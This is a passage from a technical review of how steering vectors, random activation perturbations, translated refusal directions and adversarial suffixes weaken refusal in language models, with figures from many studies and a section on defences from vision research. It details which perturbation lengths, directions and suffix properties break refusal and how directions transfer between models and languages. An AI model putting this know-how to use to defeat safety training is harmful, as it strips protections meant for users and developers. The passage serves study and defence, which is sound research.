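| 64D | 16% |
| 128D | 31% |
| Longer still | Approaches 50% |

If the boundary instead bends around refused prompts along a shared subspace of 100 dimensions, with a curvature of 0.5 in units where D is 1, a vector inside the subspace reaches the boundary at a length of 2D with either sign. A random vector from the whole space has about √(100/4,096), or 0.16, of its length inside the subspace, so it needs a length of about 13D, a fifth of what the typical vector needs in the flat model. A shared curved subspace would therefore let many vectors weaken refusal, most of them nearly perpendicular to one another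 and to the refusal direction.

### Random vectors as long as the activations

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered several open models with random vectors between 0.75 and 2 times as long as an average activation. This raised the models' rate of compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the request. Averaged over 1,000 random vectors and 100 requests, the rate was 17% for Llama 3 8B and 10% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge model had instructions to count incoherent or repetitive text as safe, so gibberish shouldn't have inflated these figures.

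The conference version of *The Rogue Scalpel* gives a lower range of 1% to 13%. The first version also reported that vectors for harmless concepts, taken from a sparse autoencoder, raised harmful compliance 2 to 4 points more than random vectors did. The conference version drops that comparison, and its abstract calls the two kinds of vector "comparable" in their potential for harm.

The flat model could explain even the higher rates. For 17% of random vectors to succeed, the boundary has to be about 0.015 times their length away. The vectors were at most twice as long as an activation, so a typical refused prompt would have to lie within about 3% of an activation's length of the boundary. This is not an absurd distance, since the typical distance in the 2016 vision experiments was only about 0.1% of an image's length. Researchers could check it by measuring the shortest perturbation that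 makes the model comply with each prompt. If it is usually much longer than 3% of the activation's length, the flat model can't explain the success of random vectors.

Korznikov and colleagues found that a vector's success on one request often barely raised its chance of working on another, which fits the flat model less well. In that model, if all refused prompts shared one normal and one distance to the boundary, a vector that worked on one would work on all. If the normals of two prompts had a cosine of 0.5, a random vector that worked on the first would work on the second 41% of the time, given an overall rate of 17%. If the normals were perpendicular, success on the first prompt would make no difference. Either the normals differ a great deal between prompts, or the flat model is inaccurate over such long distances.

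Their own counts suggest that the vectors did have something in common. The sparse-autoencoder vectors succeeded on 11% of requests on average. If each had an independent 11% chance on every request, 99% of them would have worked on at least five of the 100 requests and none would have come close to 49. In fact only 67% worked on five or more, and the most effective worked on 49. Some vectors are evidently more potent than others across many requests, though which requests they affect is hard to predict. (These counts come from the first version, so they may have changed along with the rates.)

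### The latent-perturbation study

*Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also used random vectors, both to measure how fragile refusal is and to train a defence. Each vector was a list of random numbers, rescaled to have the same mean and standard deviation as the activation it would change. Because the squared length of a list of d numbers is d(μ² + σ²), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation, each random vector was exactly as long as the activation. These perturbations, which the paper describes as minor, were proportionally much larger than the universal perturbations in vision, which were about 4% as long as the image.

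The rescaling depends on the input, so these are not universal perturbations in the strict sense. The researchers fixed the random seed, but it is unclear from the paper whether every prompt received the same draw. They tested 100 harmful requests at each layer of each model and reported both the success rate at the most vulnerable layer and the share of requests for which the attack worked at any layer.

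| Chat model | No perturbation | Most vulnerable layer | Any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 47% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11% | 43% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 42% | 92% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6% | 23% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 33% | 77% |

The rates in the last column are high partly because the attacker gets dozens of attempts at each request. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed 97% of the time. Errors by the judging model also accumulate across attempts, and in a test it agreed with human labels on only 79% of answers. The real attempts weren't independent, because a request that was vulnerable at one layer was usually vulnerable at many others. This suggests that some requests are closer than others to the boundary between refusal and compliance.

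The middle column is more informative, though picking the worst layer after seeing the results also inflates it somewhat. Random vectors raised the rate at the most vulnerable layer by 17 to 35 points in the five chat models, but they also raised it by 13 to 37 points in three base models, which haven't had refusal training. Breaking refusal training can't explain the rise in the base models, so it may not explain all of the rise in the chat models.

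The direction of the vector mattered as well as its length. With three random seeds, the rate at the most vulnerable layer of the Llama 3.1 8B chat model was 42%, 56% and 65%. If each prompt had received its own independent vector, these differences should have mostly averaged out over 100 prompts. This spread is some evidence that prompts shared vectors, and that some vectors worked better than others on many prompts.

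The flat model also considers a single push, whereas these experiments used repeated ones. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) explained in an earlier version, *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, that they perturbed the activation again before each new token and that the effects built up as the answer grew. Part of the success may therefore come from having many chances to leave a refusal rather than from crossing one boundary.

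### Vectors fitted to one prompt

In a stronger version of the attack, Gu and colleagues used the model's gradients to compute a separate vector for each prompt. This raised the success rate at the most vulnerable layer from 45% to 74% in the Qwen 2.5 7B chat model and from 41% to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. So most refused prompts have some vector that makes the model comply, but there may be no single vector that works on most prompts.

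A single vector that works on every prompt may have to be much longer than vectors fitted to each prompt. Suppose 100 refused prompts each lie at distance 1 from their own flat boundary, and the normals to these boundaries are all perpendicular to one another. A vector fitted to one prompt needs a length of only 1. A single vector that works on all 100 needs a component of 1 along each normal, so its length has to be at least √100, or 10. A vector that long may make the text incoherent. To show that a perturbation is universal, researchers have to compute it from one set of prompts and test it unchanged on others, as the vision experiments did. The any-layer rate has a similar weakness even with random vectors, because it lets the choice of layer depend on the prompt.

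The fitted vectors provide some evidence about the shape of the landscape. Gu and colleagues tracked how quickly the model's original answer became less likely along a fitted direction and along a random one, and reported slopes of 0.0033 and 0.0014, a ratio of about 2.4. In a flat landscape with 4,096 dimensions, the steepest direction would be 64 times as steep as a typical random one. The comparison suggests that the landscape isn't flat over distances this long. However, they measured these slopes at a local minimum, where all slopes are small, and the likelihood of one particular answer isn't the same as the refusal margin, so the comparison can't show how the refusal boundary bends.

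### Fort's scaling law

The idea that sheer numbers of dimensions make models vulnerable is older than this work. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, searched for perturbations that would force a model to continue a text with an exact sequence of tokens. In models with 33 million to 2.8 billion weights, the longest sequence an attacker could dictate followed the rule

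t = κfa/n,

where a is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls, f is the fraction of each activation under control, and κ is a constant for each model. The number n counts the different contexts in which the same perturbation has to work, each with its own target sequence. Control over the output thus grew in proportion to the number of activation dimensions under control. Dictating one output token took control of roughly 16 to 25 of them.

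Fort took this as support for the hypothesis that adversarial examples result from a mismatch between input and output dimensions. An image classifier takes 150,000 numbers as input and assigns one of 1,000 labels, so an attacker can adjust far more numbers than there are labels. The same reasoning applies to refusal, which has only two outcomes.

The division by n doesn't rule out universal perturbations against refusal. Under that rule, a perturbation that can dictate 100 tokens in a single context can dictate only 10 in each of ten contexts, but Fort demanded a different, arbitrary sequence in each context, whereas an attack on refusal needs the same kind of change everywhere. Choosing between refusing and complying also takes only one bit of information, compared with about 16 for choosing a token from a vocabulary of 50,000. Because Fort optimised every perturbation, the rule describes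 how much control a search can find, and it doesn't predict what a random vector will do or why different prompts should share a direction.

### Vectors built for harmless purposes

Several 2026 studies found that steering a model for another purpose can accidentally weaken refusal. (*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* concerns deliberately poisoned vectors.) In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors derived from harmless instructions, one that makes models answer more readily and one that makes them write in JSON, a structured data format. The first vector raised compliance with direct harmful requests from 2% to 38.5% in Llama 3 8B. The JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama 2 7B, while the share of valid JSON on harmless tasks rose from 61% to 74%.

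The first result is unsurprising, because the researchers built the compliance vector by contrasting refusals with compliant replies and reversing the refusal direction. The JSON vector is a better test of an unrelated direction. Xiong and colleagues explain both effects by a shrinking safety margin. This is the same explanation as in the flat model, where a vector built for any purpose can have a component that points towards compliance. Their evidence includes a two-dimensional plot in which about 60% of harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side under either vector. However, the plotting method doesn't preserve distances, and the compliance vector weakened refusal much more than the JSON vector even though nearly equal shares of prompts crossed.

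They also found that steering changed the model's word probabilities most at the start of the answer. This suggests a simpler reason why formatting matters. A refusal usually opens with a few stock words, which can't come first if the answer has to begin with a bracket. The model may then continue into a harmful answer even if its tendency to refuse has barely changed.

Overlap with the refusal direction offers a more general explanation. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski et al., 2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness in six models. On direct requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. Combined with simple jailbreak prompts, it raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the vector. The cosine similarity between a vector and the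 refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variation in this effect in five models, but only 2% in the smallest. These figures come from the attack setting with the clearest effect, and the reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model.

Removing the overlap with the refusal direction leaves most of the effect in place. Li and colleagues subtracted each vector's component along that direction before steering, and the average change in attack success shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. The overlap can still predict a vector's effect well while causing only a small part of it. Suppose refusal depends on x + 4y, and researchers have estimated the refusal direction as the x axis. The steering vectors (1, 1), (2, 2) and (−1, −1) change the total by 5, 10 and −5, exactly in proportion to their x components. Setting each x component to 0 leaves changes of 4, 8 and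 −4, a reduction of only 20%. Li and colleagues suggest that other refusal directions account for the rest of the effect, or that later layers restore the removed component.

### Can developers keep the benefit and avoid the cost?

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) looked for a better direction to remove. They trained it to restore the model's usual probability of refusing harmful requests while limiting over-refusal and changes to the steering vector's intended effect. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three steering vectors and seven kinds of request, from direct questions to automated jailbreaks.

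| Model | No steering | Original vector | Usual refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The modified vectors kept 88% to 113% of the intended effect on average, depending on the model. They also remained robust to three kinds of jailbreak not used in training. Over-refusal on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose by at most 3.2 points compared with no steering. Removing a second direction from one vector reduced attack success a little further but cut the vector's intended effect by more than half, and removing four or eight directions had no clear benefit.

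Li and Kasneci conclude that a separable part of the vector causes the loss of safety. The result for the two Qwen models doesn't quite fit that description. Removing only the harmful part should return attack success to its level without steering, but attack success fell below that level, so the modified vectors must have strengthened refusal. The experiment shows that developers can find a similar vector that has nearly the same benefit and weakens safety much less. This is what matters in practice, but it doesn't prove that the original vector consisted of a useful part and a harmful part.

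### Overlap, damage or curvature

The best-supported explanation for why vectors built for harmless purposes change refusal is that they overlap with directions that control it. General damage would not explain why some of these vectors strengthen refusal. Li and colleagues found that a vector pointing against the refusal direction reduced over-refusal, while one pointing along it greatly increased over-refusal. The usual refusal direction accounts for only part of the relevant overlap, which fits the earlier evidence that several directions affect refusal.

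The effect of random vectors is harder to explain. They could work by overlapping with the refusal direction even though their cosine with it is small, because a random vector twice as long as an activation typically moves the activation along that direction by about 3% of the activation's length. If overlap is the reason, the successful vectors should mostly be those that point away from refusal, and reversing them should make the model refuse more. But success on one request only weakly predicts success on another, which suggests that overlap with a single direction isn't the whole explanation.

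Damage to the model is a serious possibility at these lengths. Counting gibberish as safe doesn't rule this out, because a model could lose the ability to recognise harm before it loses the ability to write sentences. Gu and colleagues' perturbations raised the perplexity of the Qwen 2.5 7B chat model's answers from 4.0 to 7.8. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among at each step, so the text had become considerably less predictable. Korznikov and colleagues also found that compliance eventually fell as they lengthened the vectors, because the answers lost coherence. A fair test of damage would measure how the same random vectors affect performance on ordinary tasks and compare that with the loss of refusal.

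Either curvature or a large number of flat boundaries would explain why many unrelated vectors work. A model can avoid refusing by starting its answer with any of thousands of other tokens. If each of 200 alternatives gave a random vector an independent 0.1% chance of success, about 18% of random vectors would succeed, even with no curvature and little overlap with the usual refusal direction.

The most suggestive sign that the boundary is curved comes from reversing Li and Kasneci's steering vectors. If the boundary is flat, reversing a vector should also reverse its effect. The table shows the change in attack success, in points, at the greatest strength they tested, averaged over the three original vectors.

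| Model | Direct requests, vector subtracted | Direct requests, vector added | Automated jailbreak, vector subtracted | Automated jailbreak, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.4 | +2.0 | −17.1 | +19.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −0.3 | +5.2 | −0.7 | +47.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.3 | +24.4 | +23.6 | +29.9 |

Under the jailbreak, Qwen 2.5 7B behaves roughly as the flat model predicts. In Llama, refusal weakens whether the vectors are added or subtracted, as it would if the boundary curved around the prompts. But averaging over three vectors could also produce this pattern if some weakened refusal only when added and others only when subtracted. Separate results for each vector on the same prompts, with a check that the answers stayed coherent, would show whether a single vector weakens refusal both when added and when subtracted.

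## Do these directions transfer between inputs, languages and models?

A random vector that suppresses refusal on one request often fails on another. Directions estimated from many prompts are more reliable, but how well they transfer depends on what changes. A direction may work on new prompts of the same kind, on a different kind of prompt (such as Korean prompts when it was estimated from English ones), or in a model that wasn't used to estimate it. In image classifiers, perturbations transferred fairly well in all three cases. Activation directions in language models transfer to new inputs about as well, but transferring them between models is a different problem.

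### New inputs

Universal perturbations work almost as well on new images as on the ones used to compute them. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested them on held-out photographs, the largest drop in the share of labels changed was 2.4 points, from 86.9% to 84.5% in VGG-19. In CaffeNet, the share was slightly higher on the new photographs.

Experiments in 2024 showed that refusal directions also work on prompts that researchers did not use to compute them. This isn't very surprising, because a difference in means averages away most of what is specific to single prompts. Transfer is more limited when the reason for refusing changes. Joad and colleagues found that ablating a safety direction leaves in place many refusals made for other reasons.

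### From English to other languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages, including Arabic, Korean, Thai and Yoruba. They tested models from four families on 572 harmful prompts per language. Ablating a direction computed only from English prompts raised compliance substantially in every language. When they used a direction from German, Chinese or Thai instead, compliance in the three models they tested approached or exceeded 90% in nearly every language. Adding a direction also worked across languages. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the English direction cut compliance to 0% in most of them.

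Yoruba was the exception. With its activations unmodified, Gemma complied with 57% of harmful Yoruba requests. Ablating the English direction raised compliance to 87%, and adding it lowered compliance only to 28%.

Wang and colleagues computed a difference in means for each language and found that these vectors were roughly parallel. They say this explains the transfer, since removing one vector removes most of the others. Models still refuse much less in Yoruba, which they attribute to harmful and harmless prompts lying closer together outside English. Suppose a model refuses when a prompt's component along the shared direction exceeds 5, and this component is 9 for harmful English prompts and 1 for harmless ones, but 4 and 2 in Yoruba. The difference in means points the same way in both languages, but the model answers the harmful Yoruba prompts because their component is below 5.

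They measured the separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt, a is its average distance to prompts in its own group, harmful or harmless, and b is its average distance to prompts in the other group. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over prompts, so a higher score means the groups are better separated. The table lists these scores beside each model's compliance with harmful requests before any intervention.

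| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, compliance | Separation | Qwen 2.5 7B, compliance | Separation | Gemma 2 9B, compliance | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.496 | 9.6% | 0.389 | 0.4% | 0.306 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.218 | 13.5% | 0.241 | 1.4% | 0.288 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.227 | 14.9% | 0.196 | 3.1% | 0.283 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.241 | 21.0% | 0.214 | 4.5% | 0.276 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 | 74.0% | 0.288 | 56.6% | 0.230 |

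The explanation fits the Gemma results perfectly, since the model complies more often the worse the separation is. It doesn't fit the other two models, where Yoruba has the second-best separation but by far the highest compliance. Wang and colleagues attribute this to harmful Yoruba prompts forming a compact group that still isn't far from the harmless one. They may be right, but then the silhouette score is a poor measure of how far harmful prompts lie beyond the boundary, which is what matters in the flat model.

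In another test that comes closer to this, they took the average difference between the harmful prompts a model answered and those it refused. Subtracting this vector from the answered prompts made the model refuse nearly all of them, and adding it to the refused prompts made the model answer 20% to 70% of them. The answered prompts seem to fall short of the refusal boundary along a common direction.

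The prompts were translations of one another, so some of the similarity between the vectors must come from their shared subject matter. This makes the parallel directions weaker evidence of shared geometry, but it doesn't affect the ablation results.

Steering may also transfer between languages more easily than probes do. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) covers grammar rather than refusal, in 17 languages. Probes trained to recognise grammatical sentences in one language did worse in languages with more distant syntax (correlation of −0.66 over 272 ordered pairs), but the effect of steering did not show this pattern. Even the probe result is uncertain, because the more distant languages tended to have weaker probes to begin with.

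### From one image classifier to another

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their perturbations "doubly universal" because they also worked on networks other than the one used to compute them. The table's rows show the network on which each perturbation was computed, and the columns show the network on which it was tested. The perturbations changed no pixel value by more than 10.

| Computed on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
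|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% | 55.8% | 56.5% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 64.0% | 57.2% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 93.7% | 71.8% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 74.0% | 93.3% | 47.7% | 48.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 46.2% | 43.8% | 78.9% | 45.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 84.0% |

On average, a perturbation changed 84% of labels in the network it was computed for and 52% in the others. The best transfer, above 70%, was between networks of similar design: VGG-16 and VGG-19, and VGG-F and CaffeNet. Excluding those pairs lowers the average for transfer between networks to 49%. Transfer between two networks can also be unequal. The perturbation from VGG-16 changed 56.5% of GoogLeNet's labels, but the one from GoogLeNet changed only 39.2% of VGG-16's.

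In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues offered an explanation based on curvature. They had found a small subspace of directions along which LeNet's decision boundary bends around most images. They then computed such a subspace for NiN (Network in Network), a second network trained on CIFAR-10, and measured the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the pairs already found.

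An angle of zero means that the subspaces share a direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and two random 50-dimensional subspaces of a space that size typically have a first principal angle of about 75°. Between LeNet and NiN, the first few angles were very small, so the boundaries of both networks bend along some of the same pixel patterns, and a perturbation made from those patterns should work on both.

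They also took a direction from CaffeNet's subspace and plotted VGG-16's boundary along it for several images. The boundary bent around the image in most of the plots. This is suggestive, but they did not check whether the perturbations that transfer best lie in the shared part of the subspaces. The overlap would also arise if the networks had learned to detect the same features from the same data, as Ilyas and colleagues argued.

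### Two models with rotated coordinates

All of this relies on the 5,000th number in a picture being the brightness of the same colour at the same spot, whichever vision network receives it. Positions in an activation have no such fixed meaning across models, and activations also differ in length. A vector of 2,048 numbers from OLMo 2 1B can't be added to a Kimi K3 activation, which has 7,168.

Two models with activations of equal width can still represent refusal in different directions. Suppose each of model A's activations is a pair of numbers, and A refuses when the first exceeds 2. Model B is a copy of A with every activation rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). B's later layers are adjusted to match, so B refuses when the second number exceeds 2 and gives the same answer as A to every prompt.

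| Harmful prompt | Activation in A | A, adding (−4, 0) | Activation in B | B, adding (−4, 0) | B, adding (0, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | (5, 1): refuses | (1, 1): complies | (−1, 5): refuses | (−5, 5): refuses | (−1, 1): complies |
| Prompt 2 | (4, −2): refuses | (0, −2): complies | (2, 4): refuses | (−2, 4): refuses | (2, 0): complies |

Model B's coordinates are rotated 90° relative to model A's, so the vector (−4, 0) suppresses refusal in A but has no effect in B. Rotating the vector by the same 90° gives (0, −4), which suppresses refusal in B. If B's coordinates were rotated by 60° instead, the original vector would have half its effect in B, and if they were rotated by 180°, it would strengthen refusal. A change to a prompt's wording needs no such conversion, because both models receive the same text and respond to it in the same way.

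Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. If B's coordinates are a random rotation of A's in H dimensions, the best vector against A keeps a fraction of its effect in B equal to the cosine of a random angle. This fraction averages about √(2/(πH)) in absolute value, or 1.2% for H = 4,096, and half the time the effect is reversed. The chance of keeping at least 10% is less than 3 in a billion.

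Real models might differ by less than a random rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also trained ten image classifiers with the same design and data, changing only the random seed. Universal perturbations of the pixels worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the ones used to compute them. Perturbations of the internal layers were far less successful on the others, though they sometimes transferred partially at the earliest layer. This is the most useful comparison in the paper because it involves no language model, and it shows that transfer fails because the perturbations are applied to activations instead of inputs.

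In language models, researchers optimised vectors inserted before the prompt's tokens. They tested eight independently developed models in three groups, with all models in a group having the same width. Vectors that broke refusal in one model mostly had no effect on the others in its group. The researchers then fine-tuned one Llama model on three datasets and saved 13 versions. Attacks transferred consistently between these versions, often with no loss of strength. Activations for the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 between the fine-tuned versions, but below 0.05 between independent models. Fine-tuning evidently leaves the model's activation coordinates mostly unchanged, which fits the finding that OLMo's refusal direction hardly moved between later training stages.

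They also measured centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among many inputs in one model with the pattern in another. Some independent models scored as high as 0.99, about the same as the siblings, and the attacks still failed. This can happen because rotation leaves every distance and angle between activations unchanged, so the toy models A and B would score a perfect 1. A high CKA is therefore not evidence that a vector will work unchanged in another model, but it gives some hope that a translated one might.

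### Translating a vector

Several groups have looked for such translations. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether real models differ by roughly a rotation, as A and B do. For each of thousands of words, they computed the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to translate the directions for 300 other words from the first model to the second. They then steered the second model with each translated direction, recorded how the scores of 2,499 words other than the target changed, and compared these side effects with those of the second model's own direction for the same word.

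With a rotation, the rank correlation over 56 ordered pairs of models from different families was 0.78 in the middle of the network and 0.72 late in it. The best linear map, which can also stretch and shear, reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation achieved about 92% of the best linear map's correlation. A rotation fitted on mismatched words did not work. The method works between models of different widths by matching subspaces of equal dimension.

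These vectors were for single words, and most of the models had no chat training. Refusal is a harder case, because two developers may train their models to refuse different things and in different words. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that linear maps transferred behavioural steering vectors from Llama 3 models of 1 and 3 billion weights to one of 8 billion, with similar effects in most cases. But the method requires the two models' output vectors to have similar orientations, which is most likely for models from the same family.

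Model family does seem to matter for refusal. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) tests several ways of translating refusal steering from Llama 3.2 1B to other models. The table gives the attack success rate for the paper's method and for the best alternative.

| Receiving model | Paper's method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89.1% | 83.0% |
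| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0% | 79.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 20.4% | 51.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28.6% | 38.7% |

Translating directions between models works well within the Llama family. With the Qwen models, the new translation method did poorly and its results varied widely between runs. Some alternatives did better, but still far worse than with Llama. The best method also varied by target, so an attacker couldn't know in advance which to use.

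### A claim of universal refusal circuits

In January 2026, Cristofano's *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* reached a much stronger conclusion after transferring refusal directions between eight pairs of models, six of them from different families. Before the transfer, the receiving models refused 92% to 99% of harmful prompts. Afterwards, they refused none in the two same-family pairs and 1% to 14% in the six cross-family pairs. Scores on mathematics and coding tests barely changed.

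The study compared the translated direction with sensible controls. In one pair of models, the translated direction lowered refusals by 81 points. A random direction of the same length lowered them by 2.1 points, and deliberately mismatching the two models' layers lowered them by 5.6. Transferring a direction for mathematics raised them by 1.2. Random directions had similarly little effect in three other pairs. These results rule out general damage as the explanation and show that the direction's content matters.

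Cristofano's results don't show that the direction came from the donor model. Cristofano translated the direction using concepts that both models represent, and stresses that no harmful prompts or refusals came from the receiving model. Yet those concepts include harmful versus harmless requests and refusals versus compliant answers, both measured in the receiving model. The first contrast is roughly the usual definition of the refusal direction, so the procedure may have rediscovered the receiving model's own direction, with the donor contributing little. None of the controls tests this possibility, but repeating the experiment without the concepts closest to refusal would.

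One target model is also hard to identify, because the paper cites OpenAI's public GPT-OSS-20B but describes the model of that name as "an anonymized internal research model". The weaker results for Qwen are better evidence of what transfers between model families until somebody repeats the work with a cleaner set of concepts.

Defenders can also translate directions between models. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) describes transferring safety directions learned in one model to image and video generators. The transferred directions reduced unsafe output while keeping the pictures faithful to harmless prompts, often as well as a direction computed in the generator itself. A developer could in principle protect a new model without first collecting unsafe examples for it.

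### Why some adversarial suffixes transfer

Language models share text as an input format, roughly as image models share pixels. An adversarial suffix found on one language model can be entered into another without translation, because the second model computes its own activations from the text. Such suffixes sometimes transfer, both to new requests and to new models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examined what the successful ones have in common.

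They took 100 harmful requests and 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and recorded which combinations broke refusal. (The 100 requests are the full harmful set of a collection called JailbreakBench. Cristofano reports sampling 300 harmful prompts from the same collection, without explaining how.) They then related success to three measures:

- the request's alignment with the refusal direction before the suffix is added,
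- the shift against that direction that the suffix causes,
- the size of the shift at right angles to it.

The table shows how the odds of success change when each measure, taken alone, rises by one standard deviation. Multiplying the odds by 13 would raise a 1% chance of success to about 12%.

| Measure | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of the request | ×1.4 (not significant) | ×0.21 | ×1.1 (not significant) | ×1.1 (not significant) |
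| Shift against refusal | ×13 | ×18 | ×35 | ×3.6 |
| Shift at right angles | ×4.2 | ×1.1 | ×13 | ×2.9 |

The shift against refusal was the best predictor of transfer in every model. Similarity in meaning between a suffix's original request and the request it attacks explained at most 5% of the variation.

When Ball and colleagues combined the three measures, alignment became a significant obstacle in three of the four models, and in Vicuna it mattered more than the shift against refusal. The flat model predicts this, because a suffix succeeds if it pushes the activation past the boundary, which depends on both the starting point and the size of the push. The starting point can look irrelevant on its own because requests that start further along the refusal direction often get pushed back further too. The shift at right angles lost most of its importance in the combined analysis and changed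 sign in Vicuna and Llama 2. It probably looked important in the table because suffixes that move activations a lot tend to move them in every direction. Together, the measures and their interactions explained 69% of the variation in Qwen but only 19% in Llama 3.2, so in some models a suffix's success depends largely on other factors.

These are only correlations, and a large shift may be an effect of a successful attack rather than its cause, since a model that is about to comply will usually have a small component along the refusal direction whatever made it comply. But Yu and colleagues found that attacks failed when they restored the component, which suggests that the shift is at least partly a cause.

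There is less evidence on transfer between models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse. The same pattern held for transfer from Llama to Qwen, where a suffix was more likely to work the further it shifted activations against Qwen's own refusal direction, and less likely to work the more the request aligned with that direction. Too few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama to find any pattern.

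### What survives of the vision account

The idea that inputs share vulnerable directions applies well to language models as well as image models. A refusal direction works on new prompts and in new languages for much the same reason that a universal perturbation works on new photographs.

The vision account of transfer between models claimed that networks have similar weaknesses and that one vector can exploit them all. The suffixes show that both claims hold to a degree for text. For activations, the second claim holds only among models descended from a common ancestor. The first may still hold for independent models, in the sense that their directions correspond after translation, and the word vectors of Murphy and Brostow are good evidence for such a correspondence. For refusal itself, the evidence is strong within a model family and mixed between families. Researchers can't yet compare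 the shared curved subspaces of 2017 across language models, because they haven't established that refusal boundaries have such subspaces.

Transfer between models is also less useful to an attacker in language models than it was in vision, where someone with no access to a network could prepare the attack on a substitute. Anyone who holds a language model's weights can estimate its refusal direction directly, without transfer. A customer of a hosted service that accepts steering vectors would need to translate a direction from another model into the hosted model's coordinates. The methods tested so far fit that translation using the receiving model's weights or activations, which the service doesn't need to reveal.

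## Which defences from vision carry over to language models?

Vision researchers have protected image classifiers from universal perturbations mainly by training on the perturbations and by filtering them out of the input. A third approach is to prove that no perturbation below a certain length can do much damage. All three have counterparts for refusal in language models. But in vision the attacker adds a small pattern to a picture and has no control over the network. Someone who holds a language model's weights can make much larger changes and can switch off any defence that runs alongside the model.

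### Why a fixed set of perturbations isn't enough

The obvious defence is to compute universal perturbations, add them to the training images and retrain the network to give the correct labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this in 2016, and it helped only slightly, probably because a network can learn to resist the perturbations it has seen and stay vulnerable to many others. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suggest that the network overfits to a fixed set of perturbations.

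The remedy is to recompute the perturbation during training, but a good universal perturbation takes many images to compute, and repeating that for every small batch would be far too slow. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, found a cheaper way. They described training as a game in which one player chooses the network's weights w and the other chooses a single perturbation δ for all N training images:

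min over w of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (1/N) · Σ ℓ(w, xᵢ + δ) ].

ℓ is the training loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximum is the highest loss that one vector of limited size can cause, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce it. Training only approximates both solutions. For each batch, it changes the weights a little to lower the loss on the perturbed images, then changes δ a little to raise the loss, and carries δ over to the next batch. This takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

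The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, where the perturbation could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. After training each network, they computed a new universal perturbation against it, so the attack targeted the defended network rather than an earlier version.

| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under a universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
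| Against one-step perturbations of each image | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Against seven-step perturbations of each image | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal adversarial training | 93.5% | 91.8% |

The method also worked on ImageNet, though less completely. It raised AlexNet's accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 56.4% to 49.5%.

### Sharing a perturbation among a few images

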